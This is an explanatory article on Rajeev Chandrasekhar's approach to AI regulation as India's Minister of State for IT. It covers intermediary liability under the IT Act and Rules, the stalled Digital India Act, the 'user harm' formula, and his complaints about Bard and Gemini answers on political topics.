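# Rajeev Chandrasekhar on AI regulation as India's Minister of State for IT, 2021–2024

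## The minister's office and the law he worked with

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, an Indian politician and former telecoms entrepreneur, was Minister of State for Electronics and Information Technology from 7 July 2021 to 9 June 2024 and often spoke for the Indian government on artificial intelligence. He argued that the state should regulate AI only where it harms users, and he promised a new law to do so. He also alleged that Google's chatbots broke existing Indian law, and in March 2024 he defended a government notice that told companies to ask permission before releasing some AI models. How consistent these positions were depends partly on what a minister of his rank could decide and partly on what existing law required of technology companies.

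### A junior minister

Chandrasekhar studied electrical engineering at Manipal in southern India and took a master's degree in computer science at the Illinois Institute of Technology in 1988. In 1994 he founded BPL Mobile, which grew into one of India's major mobile operators. He sold his stake in 2005 and then set up an investment firm. He entered the upper house of Parliament in 2006 as an independent and from 2018 represented the Bharatiya Janata Party, which led the government he later joined.

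As a Minister of State, Chandrasekhar was the junior minister at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), where Ashwini Vaishnaw was the senior minister. Under rule 3 of the Cabinet Secretariat's *Government of India (Transaction of Business) Rules, 1961*, the "Minister in charge" of a department handles its business or directs how others handle it. The Cabinet Secretariat's companion rules on the allocation of business allow the President, on the Prime Minister's advice, to attach a second minister to a department "to perform such functions as may be assigned to him". A junior minister's powers therefore depend on what he is assigned, and they can be substantial. In a case on Indian Kanoon (2025), a database of Indian law, a Minister of State for Finance had approved a disciplinary charge-sheet against a senior accounts official on the basis of a three-month-old office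 order.

Press reports often call Chandrasekhar "the IT minister", though his post was Minister of State for IT. His speeches are good evidence of what the ministry was thinking, but they didn't change anyone's legal duties. To do that, Parliament had to amend a statute, or the central government had to make rules under one and publish them in the official gazette.

### Who answers for what users post

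The law Chandrasekhar worked with was the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), which the government planned from 2023 to replace. Its central concept for online speech is the intermediary. PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* defines intermediaries as entities that store or transmit data on behalf of other people, such as internet providers, online marketplaces, search engines and social media sites. In 2008 Parliament amended the Act to exempt intermediaries from liability for what those people put online. This protection, known as safe harbour, is in section 79.

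The wording is in UNODC's *Exemption from liability of intermediary in certain cases* (2000), a United Nations copy filed under the Act's original date. An intermediary "shall not be liable for any third party information" that it hosts or makes available if it meets certain conditions. It must either do no more than provide access to a system that carries other people's material, or not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or alter its contents. It must also observe "due diligence" and follow the central government's guidelines. The protection ends if the intermediary conspires in the unlawful act or helps it along, or if it fails to remove unlawful material quickly after learning of it or being notified by the government.

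In February 2021, about four months before Chandrasekhar took office, the government set out the due diligence required of intermediaries in MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* (the IT Rules). Under Rule 7, an intermediary that fails to observe the rules loses its safe harbour and becomes liable to punishment under any other applicable law.

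### What Rule 3(1)(b) requires

Chandrasekhar later cited Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules against chatbots. The rule lists content that intermediaries must make "reasonable efforts" to keep off their services. MeitY amended it twice during his term, on 28 October 2022 and 6 April 2023. The next amendment to the IT Rules came in October 2025, so the April 2023 text applied for the rest of his time in office.

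| Entry | Content covered, 2023–24 | Changes since February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | Material that belongs to someone else and that the user has no right to | None |
| (ii) | Obscene, pornographic or paedophilic material; invasions of privacy; insult or harassment based on gender; racially or ethnically objectionable material; encouragement of money laundering or gambling; online games that cause "user harm"; promotion of enmity between religious or caste groups with intent to incite violence | October 2022: defamation and libel dropped out, enmity came in. April 2023: harmful games came in |
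| (iii) | Material harmful to children | None |
| (iv) | Infringement of patents, trademarks, copyright and similar rights | None |
| (v) | Deception about where a message comes from; misinformation, or patently false or misleading information, that someone communicates "knowingly and intentionally"; claims about central government business that an official fact-check unit identifies as false | October 2022: "misinformation" came in. April 2023: the fact-check unit came in |
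| (vi) | Impersonation | None |
| (vii) | Threats to India's unity, security, sovereignty, foreign relations or public order; incitement to serious offences; insults to other nations | None |
| (viii) | Viruses and other destructive code | None |
| (ix), (x) | Online games without the required verification, and advertisements for them | New in April 2023 |
| (xi) | Anything that violates a law in force | In the list since 2021, under other numbers |

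The changes to the opening words matter more than most of the changes to the list. In 2021 an intermediary only had to tell users in its terms of service not to post anything on the list. From October 2022 it had to make reasonable efforts to stop them from doing so. The official summary in Vikaspedia's *Government notifies amendments to the Information Technology Rules 2021* says this change was meant to make the duty "not a mere formality". In April 2023 MeitY inserted the words "by itself", which extended the duty from what users post to what the intermediary itself does. Those words are probably the best textual basis for applying the rule to a company's own software.

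The rule requires only reasonable efforts, so a platform does not break it each time something on the list gets posted. The list also includes much that is legal. For instance, "ethnically objectionable" content is not generally a crime. PRS Legislative Research criticised the grounds in the 2021 rules as overbroad and a risk to free speech. When a court or the government orders a removal, the narrower Rule 3(1)(d) applies, which covers only information that some law prohibits.

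The April 2023 amendment also put Chandrasekhar's favourite phrase, "user harm", into the law. It defines the term broadly, as "any effect which is detrimental to a user or child", but does not make it a general test for technology or for AI. Every duty in this part of the rules that depends on "user harm" concerns online games. Those duties would take effect three months after the government had approved at least three self-regulatory bodies for gaming, unless it chose to apply them earlier.

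### An example: one unlawful post

If a user of a social network posts a call to attack a neighbouring community's shops, the user is legally responsible for the post from the moment it goes up. The network is not liable as long as it neither wrote nor altered the post and has done its due diligence.

If another user complains, the network must acknowledge the complaint within 24 hours and, because incitement is on the list, resolve it within 72. (For nude images and impersonation, including "artificially morphed images", it must act within 24 hours.) A complainant who dislikes the outcome can appeal to a Grievance Appellate Committee, created by the October 2022 amendments. A network that ignores its deadlines breaks the IT Rules and, under Rule 7, risks losing its protection. However, the complaint alone does not give the network "actual knowledge" under section 79. Rule 3(1)(d) requires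 a court order or a government notification for that, as the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, has since repeated.

If the order arrived at nine on a Wednesday morning in 2023–24, the network had 36 hours, until nine on Thursday evening, to remove the post. It kept its safe harbour if it met that deadline, and also if it had removed the post earlier of its own accord. If it left the post up, it lost safe harbour. A prosecutor or claimant would still have to show that the network had broken some other law, but the network could no longer defend itself by saying that the words were someone else's. In February 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026), the government cut the 36 hours to three, which would move the deadline in this example to noon on Wednesday. Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket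 protection' for social media platforms* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the government was also considering whether to make platforms liable for content that their algorithms promote.

All of this assumes that somebody else wrote the post. A chatbot composes its own answers, so it is hard to see how the company behind it could claim not to "select or modify" the text. The Act does not settle whether such a company is an intermediary. According to *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), the government was still telling Parliament in July 2026 that this depends on what the particular service does.

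### What an advisory can do

An advisory is a notice in which a ministry tells companies how it expects them to act. It is more formal than a speech but less formal than a rule. To make a rule, MeitY invokes its power under section 87 of the IT Act and publishes the text in the gazette. It does neither when it issues an advisory. Section 79 requires intermediaries to follow guidelines that the government "may prescribe", but in Indian statutes "prescribe" ordinarily means to set out in formal rules.

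Until 2026 no rule made safe harbour depend on obeying an advisory, and platforms could contest one or delay acting on it "without consequence", in the words of ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026). The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva differs slightly, saying that platforms complied to manage risk, which seems more accurate. An advisory normally points to an existing rule and gives the ministry's reading of it. If a company ignores the advisory and a court agrees with the ministry's reading, the company loses safe harbour for breaking the rule. An advisory cannot extend a rule to conduct the rule does not cover.

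MeitY later tried to give its advisories legal force. Its *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026), dated 30 March, proposed a new Rule 3(4), which would require intermediaries to comply with the ministry's written advisories, directions and guidelines as part of their due diligence under section 79. Each document would have to state its legal basis and be consistent with the Act. No such rule had existed, even in draft, while Chandrasekhar was minister. The ministry called the amendments "clarificatory and procedural", but they would make following its advice a condition of legal protection. On 22 August the rule was still not in force, though an official said the ministry might soon bring it into force separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). MeitY kept issuing advisories in the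 meantime. One from December 2026, covered in Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026), called on platforms to share government takedown notices with the users affected.

### Open, safe and trusted, accountable

In his first year, Chandrasekhar contributed a set of principles. On 27 November 2021, at the first India Internet Governance Forum, he said that the internet should be "open, safe and trusted and accountable for all", the news agency ANI (2021) reported. He repeated the message at a Meta event on 15 December, where, according to Rediff (2021), he promised to keep a few big corporations from dominating the internet and spoke of protecting the women, children and pensioners among a billion Indian users from cybercrime. The newspaper Udayavani reported that he added that the internet should be accountable to "the users, and the consumers". By 11 January 2022, at a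 Microsoft conference, he was calling openness, safety and trust, and accountability "three attributes to policymaking", according to Business Today's *Internet in India will always be open says Union Minister Rajeev Chandrashekhar* (2022).

These remarks are about the internet and large platforms, and none of them mentions AI. In The Strategist's *Like minded nations must cooperate to ensure internet remains open safe*, he called such platforms "big islands of commercial dominance" and said they owed Indian users legal accountability. The October 2022 amendments put some of this into law, and the government said they served an open, safe, trusted and accountable internet. They made platforms accountable to users through appeals to a three-member committee, and the central government appoints all three members.

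Udayavani's *Govt’s efforts to make big tech Cos accountable* reports that he called safety, trust, accountability and openness "contradictory principles" and said that safety and trust were very important for public policy. He did not say how to rank the principles when they conflict. In the same remarks he warned against "very hardcoded" legislation and asked for laws that could evolve.

Chandrasekhar took up AI in November 2022, when India became chair of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a forum of governments. Addressing its Tokyo meeting by video, he promised "adequate guardrails to prevent misuse and user harm", according to Indian Bureaucracy's *India takes over as Council Chair of Global Partnership on AI*. On 22 November he urged member states to work out common rules on data governance and user safety that would have "as much to do with the internet as to do with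 AI", as quoted in ANI's *India calls on global AI group members to come up with framework* (2022). OpenAI released ChatGPT eight days later. At this point he had no separate doctrine for AI and applied to it the concern about user harm that he already had about platforms.

A year later he gave a slightly different account of the history. According to The Hans India's *After UK, India summit to pave the way for global framework*, he told reporters after returning from the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023 that the government had begun setting out its principles for current and future technology about two years earlier. Those principles, he said, were openness, safety and trust, and accountability. His dates are right almost to the month, but in 2021 he had been talking about companies that carry other people's content.

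## User harm and the proposed Digital India Act, 2023

On 5 April 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Ashwini Vaishnaw gave the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, a written answer on AI. The government, he wrote, was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence", Deccan Herald reported. According to CIO Insider's *The Government is not Considering any Law to Regulate the Growth*, he acknowledged the dangers of biased decisions, invasions of privacy, opaque systems and doubt about who is responsible when AI causes harm. He said government agencies were working on standards for responsible AI and pointed to papers on the subject by NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank.

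Chandrasekhar, Vaishnaw's junior minister, had already presented a rather different plan. On 9 March, in Bengaluru, he had opened consultations on a Digital India Act, which would replace the IT Act and, among much else, define and regulate "hi-risk AI systems". Mehra (2023), in *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, read the government's statements of April and June 2023 as a "U-turn" from no regulation to regulation, but the plan to regulate came four weeks before the April denial. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), a study for the think tank Carnegie India that drew on interviews with officials, attributed the government's wavering to internal disagreement, which seems likelier.

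The two statements can be reconciled. Vaishnaw ruled out an AI law and measures to slow AI's growth. Chandrasekhar wanted neither, as he was planning a general internet law with some provisions on AI. Still, a member of Parliament who had read only the written answer would hardly have guessed that the same ministry was asking the public how to test high-risk AI.

### The Bengaluru slides

In the slide deck *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023), Chandrasekhar argued that India needed a new law because the internet had changed since the old one was written. The number of Indians online had grown from 5.5 million in 2000 to 850 million in 2023, and the single type of intermediary had become many. He also argued that the platforms' own policing was "not enough", even though over a few months of 2022 Meta had acted on 3.27 billion pieces of content and WhatsApp had banned 9.7 million Indian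 accounts.

The proposed Act had ten chapters. The fifth was "Online Safety and Trust including User Harm" and the ninth "Emerging Technologies, Risks and Guard Rails". No slide explains what the ninth would contain, and the proposals on AI are scattered through the others:

| Part of the plan | Proposal on AI |
|---|---|
| Open internet | Protect innovation so that AI and other new technologies can develop |
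| Online safety and trust | Define high-risk AI systems and regulate them through a legal and institutional framework for quality testing; check them for security flaws; examine AI that targets advertisements or moderates content |
| Users' rights | Rights against discrimination and against automated decision-making |
| Accountability | Algorithmic transparency, periodic risk assessments by digital companies, ethical use of AI tools |
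| Intermediaries | List AI as a type of intermediary, with separate rules for each type |

These proposals are headings for a law, without the legal provisions themselves. Chandrasekhar did not say what makes a system high-risk, who would test it or what would happen if it failed. A right against automated decisions could mean a right to refuse them, to get an explanation or to appeal to a person, and the cost to a bank or an employer would differ greatly among the three.

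The row on intermediaries had the largest implications. Chandrasekhar listed AI among them and asked, "Should there be 'Safe Harbour' at all for intermediaries?" He left the question open on the slides. Without that protection, a social network would have to answer for its users' posts, much as a chatbot company may already have to answer for its chatbot's output. It would then matter far less whether the chatbot company counts as an intermediary.

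Chandrasekhar wanted the law to be easy to change. It would set out principles, and the government would fill in the detail through rules it could update as technology and markets developed. This fits his earlier complaint about "very hardcoded" legislation, but it also means that much of what companies had to do would depend on the ministry rather than on Parliament. To settle disputes, he proposed a specialised body for civil and criminal online offences.

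The "Way Forward" slide lists the ministry's core team for the project, starting with "MOS", the Minister of State. So the project was more Chandrasekhar's own than the April answer to Parliament was.

### What he said in Mumbai and Delhi

Chandrasekhar held a second consultation in Mumbai on 23 May 2023, with about 300 participants, most of them online. Businessworld reported that he told them he was not a "big fan" of regulating emerging technologies, and that the government would regulate AI only on the basis of user harm and would ban nothing "in the innovation space" without a link to such harm. He wanted India to lead in AI "with guardrails defined", and he invited companies to suggest guardrails for blockchain and Web 3.0, a loose name for internet services built on blockchain.

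Under Chandrasekhar's proposed Act, ministries and sectoral regulators, such as the Reserve Bank of India and the securities regulator SEBI, could add their own safeguards. This makes sense for a bank's credit model, because the Reserve Bank already knows how banks lend. In December 2024 the Reserve Bank announced a committee on the responsible use of AI in finance, according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). But a general-purpose chatbot belongs to no sector, so MeitY is the only obvious regulator for it.

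At an event in Delhi on 9 June marking nine years of Narendra Modi's government, he gave the formula its best-known wording, saying that "our approach towards AI or any regulation" was to "regulate it through the prism of user harm" (quoted in PSU Watch's *Govt will regulate AI, other tech from perspective of harm*). He said platforms operating in India would have to "mitigate user harm" to digital nagriks, or digital citizens, his usual term for Indian internet users. He contrasted this with the previous, Congress-led government's version of section 79, which he said had given big technology companies a free run.

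Chandrasekhar called the approach a new philosophy that had begun in 2014, the year Modi took office. Five months later, he dated the government's principles for technology to about 2021. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the later date fits his speeches better. The term had entered the IT Rules only two months before he spoke in Delhi.

### What the harm test leaves open

The formula makes it clear enough that the state does not object to AI as such, and that a company that harms nobody should face little intervention from the ministry. But it requires at least three more decisions before it can work as a legal test.

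One question is whose harm counts. Chandrasekhar spoke of users and digital nagriks, but the people AI harms are often not the ones using it. If a bank uses a model to screen loan applications, the bank is the user, and a person wrongly refused a loan may not know that the model exists. Someone whose face appears in a fake pornographic video, or whom a police camera misidentifies, is not the user either. An activist whom Mohanty and Sahu interviewed wanted the state's own use of AI addressed immediately, because it is more likely to affect people's legal rights. The proposed right against automated decisions would help the loan applicant, so Chandrasekhar probably did not mean "user" in the narrow sense. But he kept using the word, and a court might well take it literally.

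It is also unclear how serious the harm must be. The harms on the slides range from revenge pornography and stalking to trolling and "gaslighting", which means manipulating people into doubting their own memory or judgement. The gaming rules of April 2023 also set a low threshold, counting any "detrimental" effect as harm. By that standard, nearly every popular service harms some users, so a promise to regulate only in cases of harm rules out very little regulation. Chandrasekhar complained on the slides that the IT Act had no separate approaches to harmful and to illegal content, which suggests that he wanted to treat lawful but harmful material differently, but he didn't say how.

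The third decision is whether a regulator should look for harm a system has already caused or harm it is likely to cause, because "linked with user harm" could mean either.

### Harm or risk

A legal expert who objected to this approach told Mohanty and Sahu that AI law should be based on risk rather than harm, because by the time there is harm to act on, it "has already occurred". The definition of risk they use combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so risk can be high before anything has gone wrong.

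Before launch, the bank's model has harmed no one. But if it wrongly rejects one applicant in 200 and the bank receives 40,000 applications a year, the bank should expect 200 wrongful refusals in the first year. A regulator that looks at risk can ask for the error rate before launch, while one that waits for harm must rely on complaints, which may be slow to come because rejected applicants seldom learn the reason. The case for asking beforehand is stronger for systems whose first failure could kill people.

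Waiting to regulate has some merit, because rules made in advance rest on guesses and impose costs on harmless products too. Mohanty and Sahu cite the European Commission's estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems by risk, would cost between €1.6 billion and €3.3 billion. They also point out that nobody can estimate a risk well without evidence of past harm, and they advise India to collect that evidence before it classifies anything as high-risk. They criticize the government more mildly than the lawyer does, saying that the government listed mitigating user harm among its aims without explaining why this required regulation in each case.

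Chandrasekhar's best reply to the lawyer is in his own slides. He proposed periodic risk assessments and a framework for testing the quality of high-risk systems, both of which are ways to find faults before they hurt people. For spy-camera glasses and other invasive devices, he went further and proposed strict regulation "before market entry". On this reading, the law is meant to prevent harm, and the state need not wait for harm to happen before it acts. The lawyer's objection would then apply to the slogan but not to the plan.

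The reply is only partly convincing. Unlike the proposal on devices, the one on AI does not say that testing must come before release, though testing a dangerous system afterwards would be of little use. In Mumbai and Delhi, Chandrasekhar also talked about guardrails and mitigation, and companies that heard "no bans unless linked to harm" could reasonably conclude that they were free to launch first. The ministry's request in March 2024 that they seek permission for some models was therefore more surprising.

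### Jobs

A worker who loses a job to AI is not a user either, and Chandrasekhar treated employment as a separate and less urgent matter. In Delhi he said that AI would not threaten jobs in the next few years but might do so after five to seven years, between 2028 and 2030. Mehra quotes him as saying that AI was "task-oriented" and "cannot reason or use logic", whereas most jobs need both. He added that it might learn to do so within a few years.

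Mehra replied that this was only partly right. Many jobs in India are mostly routine, low-skill tasks, which a machine can take over without being able to reason. The objection is good because it accepts what Chandrasekhar said about the technology and disputes only what he said about jobs. The period his forecast covered has not ended, but AI systems have already learned to reason, so the main basis for his reassurance is gone.

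The parliamentary committee's report of March 2026 repeats a forecast that AI will add 4.7 million technology jobs in India by 2027. But in August 2026, Jain and Tiwari argued in *India's AI Reckoning* that technology companies were already restructuring their workforces aggressively and that an Indian AI law should put retraining and income support first. A test based on harm to users would not obviously provide for either.

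### The bill that never came

Chandrasekhar set a very short timetable for the bill. On 9 March 2023 he said that the draft would probably come out in April, after two more rounds of discussion, according to Business Standard's *Rules for invasive gadgets likely under Digital India Act*. The public would then have 45 to 60 days to comment, the bill would be ready for Parliament in July, and he expected a law within the year. Yet his list of steps began with a comparative study of "all relevant global laws" on the internet and technology, to be done before drafting, and he wanted the statute to last ten years.

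| Promise | Due | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Draft Digital India Act, as announced in Bengaluru | April 2023 | No draft |
| The same draft, on a later timetable | June 2023 | No draft |
| Bill ready for Parliament | July 2023 | No bill |
| Digital India Act in place | End of 2023 | The IT Act stayed in force |
| Draft framework for regulating AI | June or July 2024 | None by then; guidelines without statutory force in November 2025 |

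In his last promise, reported by Inc42 in February 2024, he said draft AI legislation would be ready by June or July. He left office on 9 June.

The Digital India Act was meant to be part of a larger set of laws. Parliament passed two others from the set in 2023, a data protection act and a replacement for the colonial penal code. The Digital India Act was much broader than the data protection law, covering competition, children's safety, online speech and AI, and this breadth is a plausible reason it failed. Mohanty and Sahu found that by November 2024 MeitY was considering amending the IT Act because that would be faster than passing a new statute. The bill was still stalled in December 2025 (Singh, 2025, *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled*).

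In 2025, by then out of office, Chandrasekhar said that the IT Act still needed replacing. But in July of that year, MeitY set up a committee to draft a framework for AI governance and told it to draw on existing laws, according to the Press Information Bureau.

### Indian AI legislation in late 2026

The result was the India AI Governance Guidelines, which MeitY released on 5 November 2025. At the launch, the government's principal scientific adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, called "Do No Harm" the framework's core principle (Press Information Bureau, 2025). Officials nonetheless described the approach as "risk-based", the term Chandrasekhar's critics had preferred.

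Jitin Prasada, who held Chandrasekhar's old post, gave the clearest official statement of the law six weeks later, on 19 December 2025. He told the upper house, the Rajya Sabha, that a new "horizontal" AI law covering all sectors was "not required at this stage". His answer is in the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). Despite that title, Prasada said that the guidelines created no independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies, and relied on the IT Act, the data protection law and sectoral regulators. The role of sectoral regulators thus survived from Chandrasekhar's 2023 plan, but its specialised body for disputes and statutory testing framework did not.

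That position lasted about half a year. In February 2026 the government addressed deepfakes by amending the IT Rules, which now define AI-generated content. By late April a new official body, the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group, was preparing to push for a single legal framework for AI companies, including chatbot makers (Aryan, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, 2026). On 3 July S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, said existing law had been adequate so far but "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", though he would not give a date (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026).

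On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, with safety as its most important subject. He listed "user harm" among the concerns, along with deepfakes, cybersecurity and psychological disorders, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). Chandrasekhar's phrase remained in use after his bill had come to nothing, though only as one concern among several. Vaishnaw also said that law alone could not regulate AI and that industry had to take "the primary responsibility". On 23 October he said that the risks of AI now warranted a law, which EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) contrasted with the government's position of the previous December. This also reversed Vaishnaw's own answer to the Lok Sabha in April 2023.

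The consultation paper did not appear that month. On 6 December 2026, the ministry attributed the delay to recent advances in AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). India had no AI statute or published bill, and the main law that applied was still the one Chandrasekhar had described in Bengaluru as out of date.

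## Summit speeches and complaints against Google's chatbots, November 2023 to February 2024

On 1 November 2023 Chandrasekhar spoke at the opening session of the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park for governments, companies and researchers. He was sterner than he had been in Mumbai and Delhi earlier that year. He said governments had learned over 10 to 15 years that "by allowing innovation to get ahead of regulation" they had let in the toxicity, misinformation and "weaponisation" of social media, and that they should not do the same with AI. He also called for a new framework with greater accountability "on the issue of user harm", according to Daily Excelsior's *Must avert toxicity of social media for AI to represent goodness*. His harm test had left open whether the state should wait for harm or act when harm is likely. His argument that regulation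 must not fall behind innovation suggests that it should act when harm is likely.

Two days later, back in Delhi, he told reporters that India had argued at the summit that nobody should demonise technology to the point where "we regulate it out of existence", The Hans India reported. In the same briefing he said the government had "always argued that innovation must not get ahead of regulation". "Always" is a stretch, since in May he had told companies in Mumbai that he was not a "big fan" of regulating emerging technologies. But his two statements at the briefing are compatible, since a government can put legal duties on platforms early and also want people to use AI widely, which seems to be roughly what he meant. At a conference in Bengaluru in December he called AI "the greatest invention of our times" and complained of a narrative that was "demonising AI", but he also said that governments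 "must move away from light touch regulation", according to Storyboard18. He did not say how much regulation would amount to demonising.

He also predicted that the Global Partnership on AI would discuss the risks further in Delhi in December, and that by the next summit, in South Korea in 2024, "we will have the global framework in place". The Seoul summit of May 2024 instead produced joint declarations and voluntary safety commitments from companies, none of them binding on any government. Less than two weeks after making the prediction, he was applying an Indian rule to an American chatbot.

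### Bard and the OpIndia article

The chatbot was Bard, which Google renamed Gemini in February 2024. An X user had asked it to summarise an article from OpIndia, a right-wing Indian news site, and Bard had declined, calling the site a "biased and unreliable source". According to Swarajya, an Indian magazine, the user also asked for a list of biased and false media. The list included one of Modi's social media accounts but, the user complained, no liberal outlets. The user thought this was dangerous because police forces, courts and government departments might come to rely on such systems.

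*Platforms with algo biases not protected under IT rule* (Mishra, 2023) quotes Chandrasekhar's reply on X on 16 November. He wrote that biased search results, algorithms and AI models were "real violations of the safety and trust obligations" in Rule 3(1)(b), the content list in the IT Rules. He added that anyone aggrieved could file an FIR (a first information report, with which Indian police open a criminal investigation) and that safe harbour "will not apply to these cases".

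The advice about police complaints is odd even if Bard was biased. Breaking the IT Rules is not itself a crime, so the complainant would have to identify an offence, and declining to summarise an article isn't one. OpIndia might have argued that the word "unreliable" defamed it, but Indian police cannot ordinarily register an FIR for defamation, and the injured party has to go to a magistrate.

A later case suggests that OpIndia would not have done much better in a civil court. IndiaMart, an online marketplace, sued OpenAI in December 2025 because ChatGPT would not show its links. OpenAI explained that IndiaMart was on a US government list of "notorious markets" associated with intellectual property violations. IndiaMart called this discriminatory because ChatGPT still showed other marketplaces on the list. On 20 May 2026 the Calcutta High Court refused to order OpenAI to include the links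 while the suit continued. According to the law firm JSA's note on the case, *ChatGPT is not an Intermediary says Calcutta High Court* (2026), the court found that IndiaMart had shown no legal right to visibility on a private AI platform. It treated OpenAI's reliance on the list as a business decision that was not for the courts to review. The ruling is provisional, but IndiaMart's complaint of unequal treatment was much like the one about Bard.

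### Gemini's answer about Modi

The next complaint, in February 2024, concerned Prime Minister Modi. An X user posted screenshots in which someone had asked Gemini whether Modi was a fascist and asked similar questions about Donald Trump and the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. The Indian reports from the time name Zelenskyy, but Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* names the Chinese leader Xi Jinping instead.

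Gemini described Modi as "accused of implementing policies that some experts have characterised as fascist". It attributed the accusations to several factors, including the BJP's "crackdown on dissent" and "its use of violence against religious minorities". It called the question about Zelenskyy "complex and highly contested" and said it required nuance. It did not answer the question about Trump, replying that elections are a "complex topic with fast-changing information" and sending the user to Google Search, according to Scroll.in's *‘IT Act violation’, says Union minister on Google AI tool’s reply* (2024). The Trump reply looks like a stock response to questions about elections, so it probably doesn't reflect a judgement about Trump.

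**23 February.** A journalist associated with the news site Firstpost called Gemini "downright malicious" on X and asked the government to take note. Chandrasekhar responded within 12 hours, according to The Wire. He wrote that Gemini's responses were "direct violations" of Rule 3(1)(b) and "violations of several provisions of the Criminal code". He also tagged Google and his own ministry. Deccan Herald's *Is Modi fascist?* (2024) interpreted the tagging as a sign of further action.

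On 24 February 2024, Google replied that it had "worked quickly to address this issue". It said Gemini was "built as a creativity and productivity tool" and might not always be reliable on current events and politics. Chandrasekhar answered the same day that safety and trust were a legal obligation of platforms and that "'Sorry Unreliable' does not exempt from law". He added that India's digital nagriks "are not to be experimented on" with unreliable models. Telangana Today's *‘Digital Nagriks’ not to be experimented with ‘unreliable’ AI models* (2024) reports both statements.

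Two errors about the episode have circulated since. The Wire opened its report by stating that Gemini "had said yes" to the question about Modi, though it quoted the answer a few lines later. Gemini reported an accusation and attributed the word "fascist" to unnamed experts, which is much weaker than a yes. Its answer still wasn't neutral, because it treated the BJP's use of violence as a fact. Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) wrongly reports that Chandrasekhar denounced Gemini's handling of the question as "malicious". The word is not in his post and seems to have been the Firstpost journalist's.

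The Wire also cited an internal memo by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as evidence that the company had "buckled" over the Modi answer. Pichai called biased responses "completely unacceptable" in the memo, but Fortune (2024) links the memo to a different scandal, over Gemini's pictures of the US Founding Fathers as black.

### Whether Google received a notice

On 23 February, The Tribune's *AI tool's reply on PM has Google in trouble* reported that the ministry was planning a show-cause notice, which requires the recipient to explain why the government should not act against it. The next day, Telangana Today wrote that the ministry was "in the process of issuing" the notice, but The Tribune's *AI tool ‘not reliable’* reported that the ministry had already demanded an explanation. By 4 March, Chandrasekhar had said that the ministry had sent a notice and that Google had apologised,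 according to Lokmat Times' *Google Apologizes to Indian Govt for Gemini's Unreliable Results on PM Modi* (2024).

The ministry probably did send Google something in late February, but the best evidence is the minister's own account, and the ministry does not appear to have published the document. The claim that Google apologised also rests on his account, since Google's public statement included an explanation and a promise to improve but no apology. Much more is known about the ministry's notice to X of 2 January 2026, issued after users of X's chatbot Grok had flooded the platform with explicit images of people who had not consented. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Controversy over Grok's images*, the ministry cited the duties it thought X had neglected, demanded a report on corrective action and then called X's reply "inadequate".

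In an interview with the broadcaster NDTV on 4 March, Chandrasekhar warned that Google had left itself open to criminal prosecution. He said that doing something wrong and then apologising was "certainly not what the law expects them to do", as quoted in WebJosh's *Can't Get Away With Saying Sorry*. No prosecution seems to have followed.

### Whose words, and what kind of company

The difficulty with his legal claim is that a chatbot's answer is hard to call user content. Once someone had posted the screenshot on X, the sentence about Modi was part of a user's post, and X had safe harbour for it on the usual conditions. In Gemini, the user had typed only a short question, and Google's model had composed the sentence. Supreme Court Observer makes this point about Grok, noting that users supply prompts but the platform controls the training data, the model's configuration and the filters that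 shape the output.

That alone doesn't defeat Chandrasekhar's claim. Since April 2023, the words "by itself" in Rule 3(1)(b) had extended the rule to an intermediary's own output. The Wire overlooked those words when it objected that the rule only directs intermediaries to restrain their users. If Google is an intermediary when it runs Gemini, the rule applies to Gemini's answers.

It is doubtful that Google is an intermediary. The IT Act's definition includes anyone who "provides any service with respect to" another person's electronic record, and arguably a prompt is a record and answering it is a service. But the same reading would make an intermediary of an astrologer who answers questions by email, which suggests that it is too broad. Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a law firm's summary of the government's AI guidelines of November 2025, reports that the committee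 behind them asked for clarity on how the Act classifies generative AI systems. The summary calls it "questionable" whether the definition covers them.

The Calcutta High Court went further in the IndiaMart case, reasoning that a search engine works like a directory, whereas a language model writes new text in response to a query. It therefore took the provisional view that ChatGPT is an "originator", the Act's term for someone who generates or sends a message, and called it "an active participant rather than a mere intermediary". The Act's definition of an originator excludes intermediaries, so a service cannot be both for the same message. The court left the final decision for trial, after expert evidence.

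On the other side, *Unpacking MeitY's Proposed IT Rules Amendments* notes that generative AI tools could qualify as intermediaries and deserve the same protection as other conduits. But it also describes a judgment that denied Google safe harbour for its advertising business because Google's software predicted clicks and decided which advertisements to show. If choosing among other people's advertisements is too much control for safe harbour, composing an answer would seem to be too. In July 2026 the government was reviewing whether AI companies should have safe harbour at all, according to Outlook Business' *What Is Safe Harbour and Why Is India Rethinking It*.

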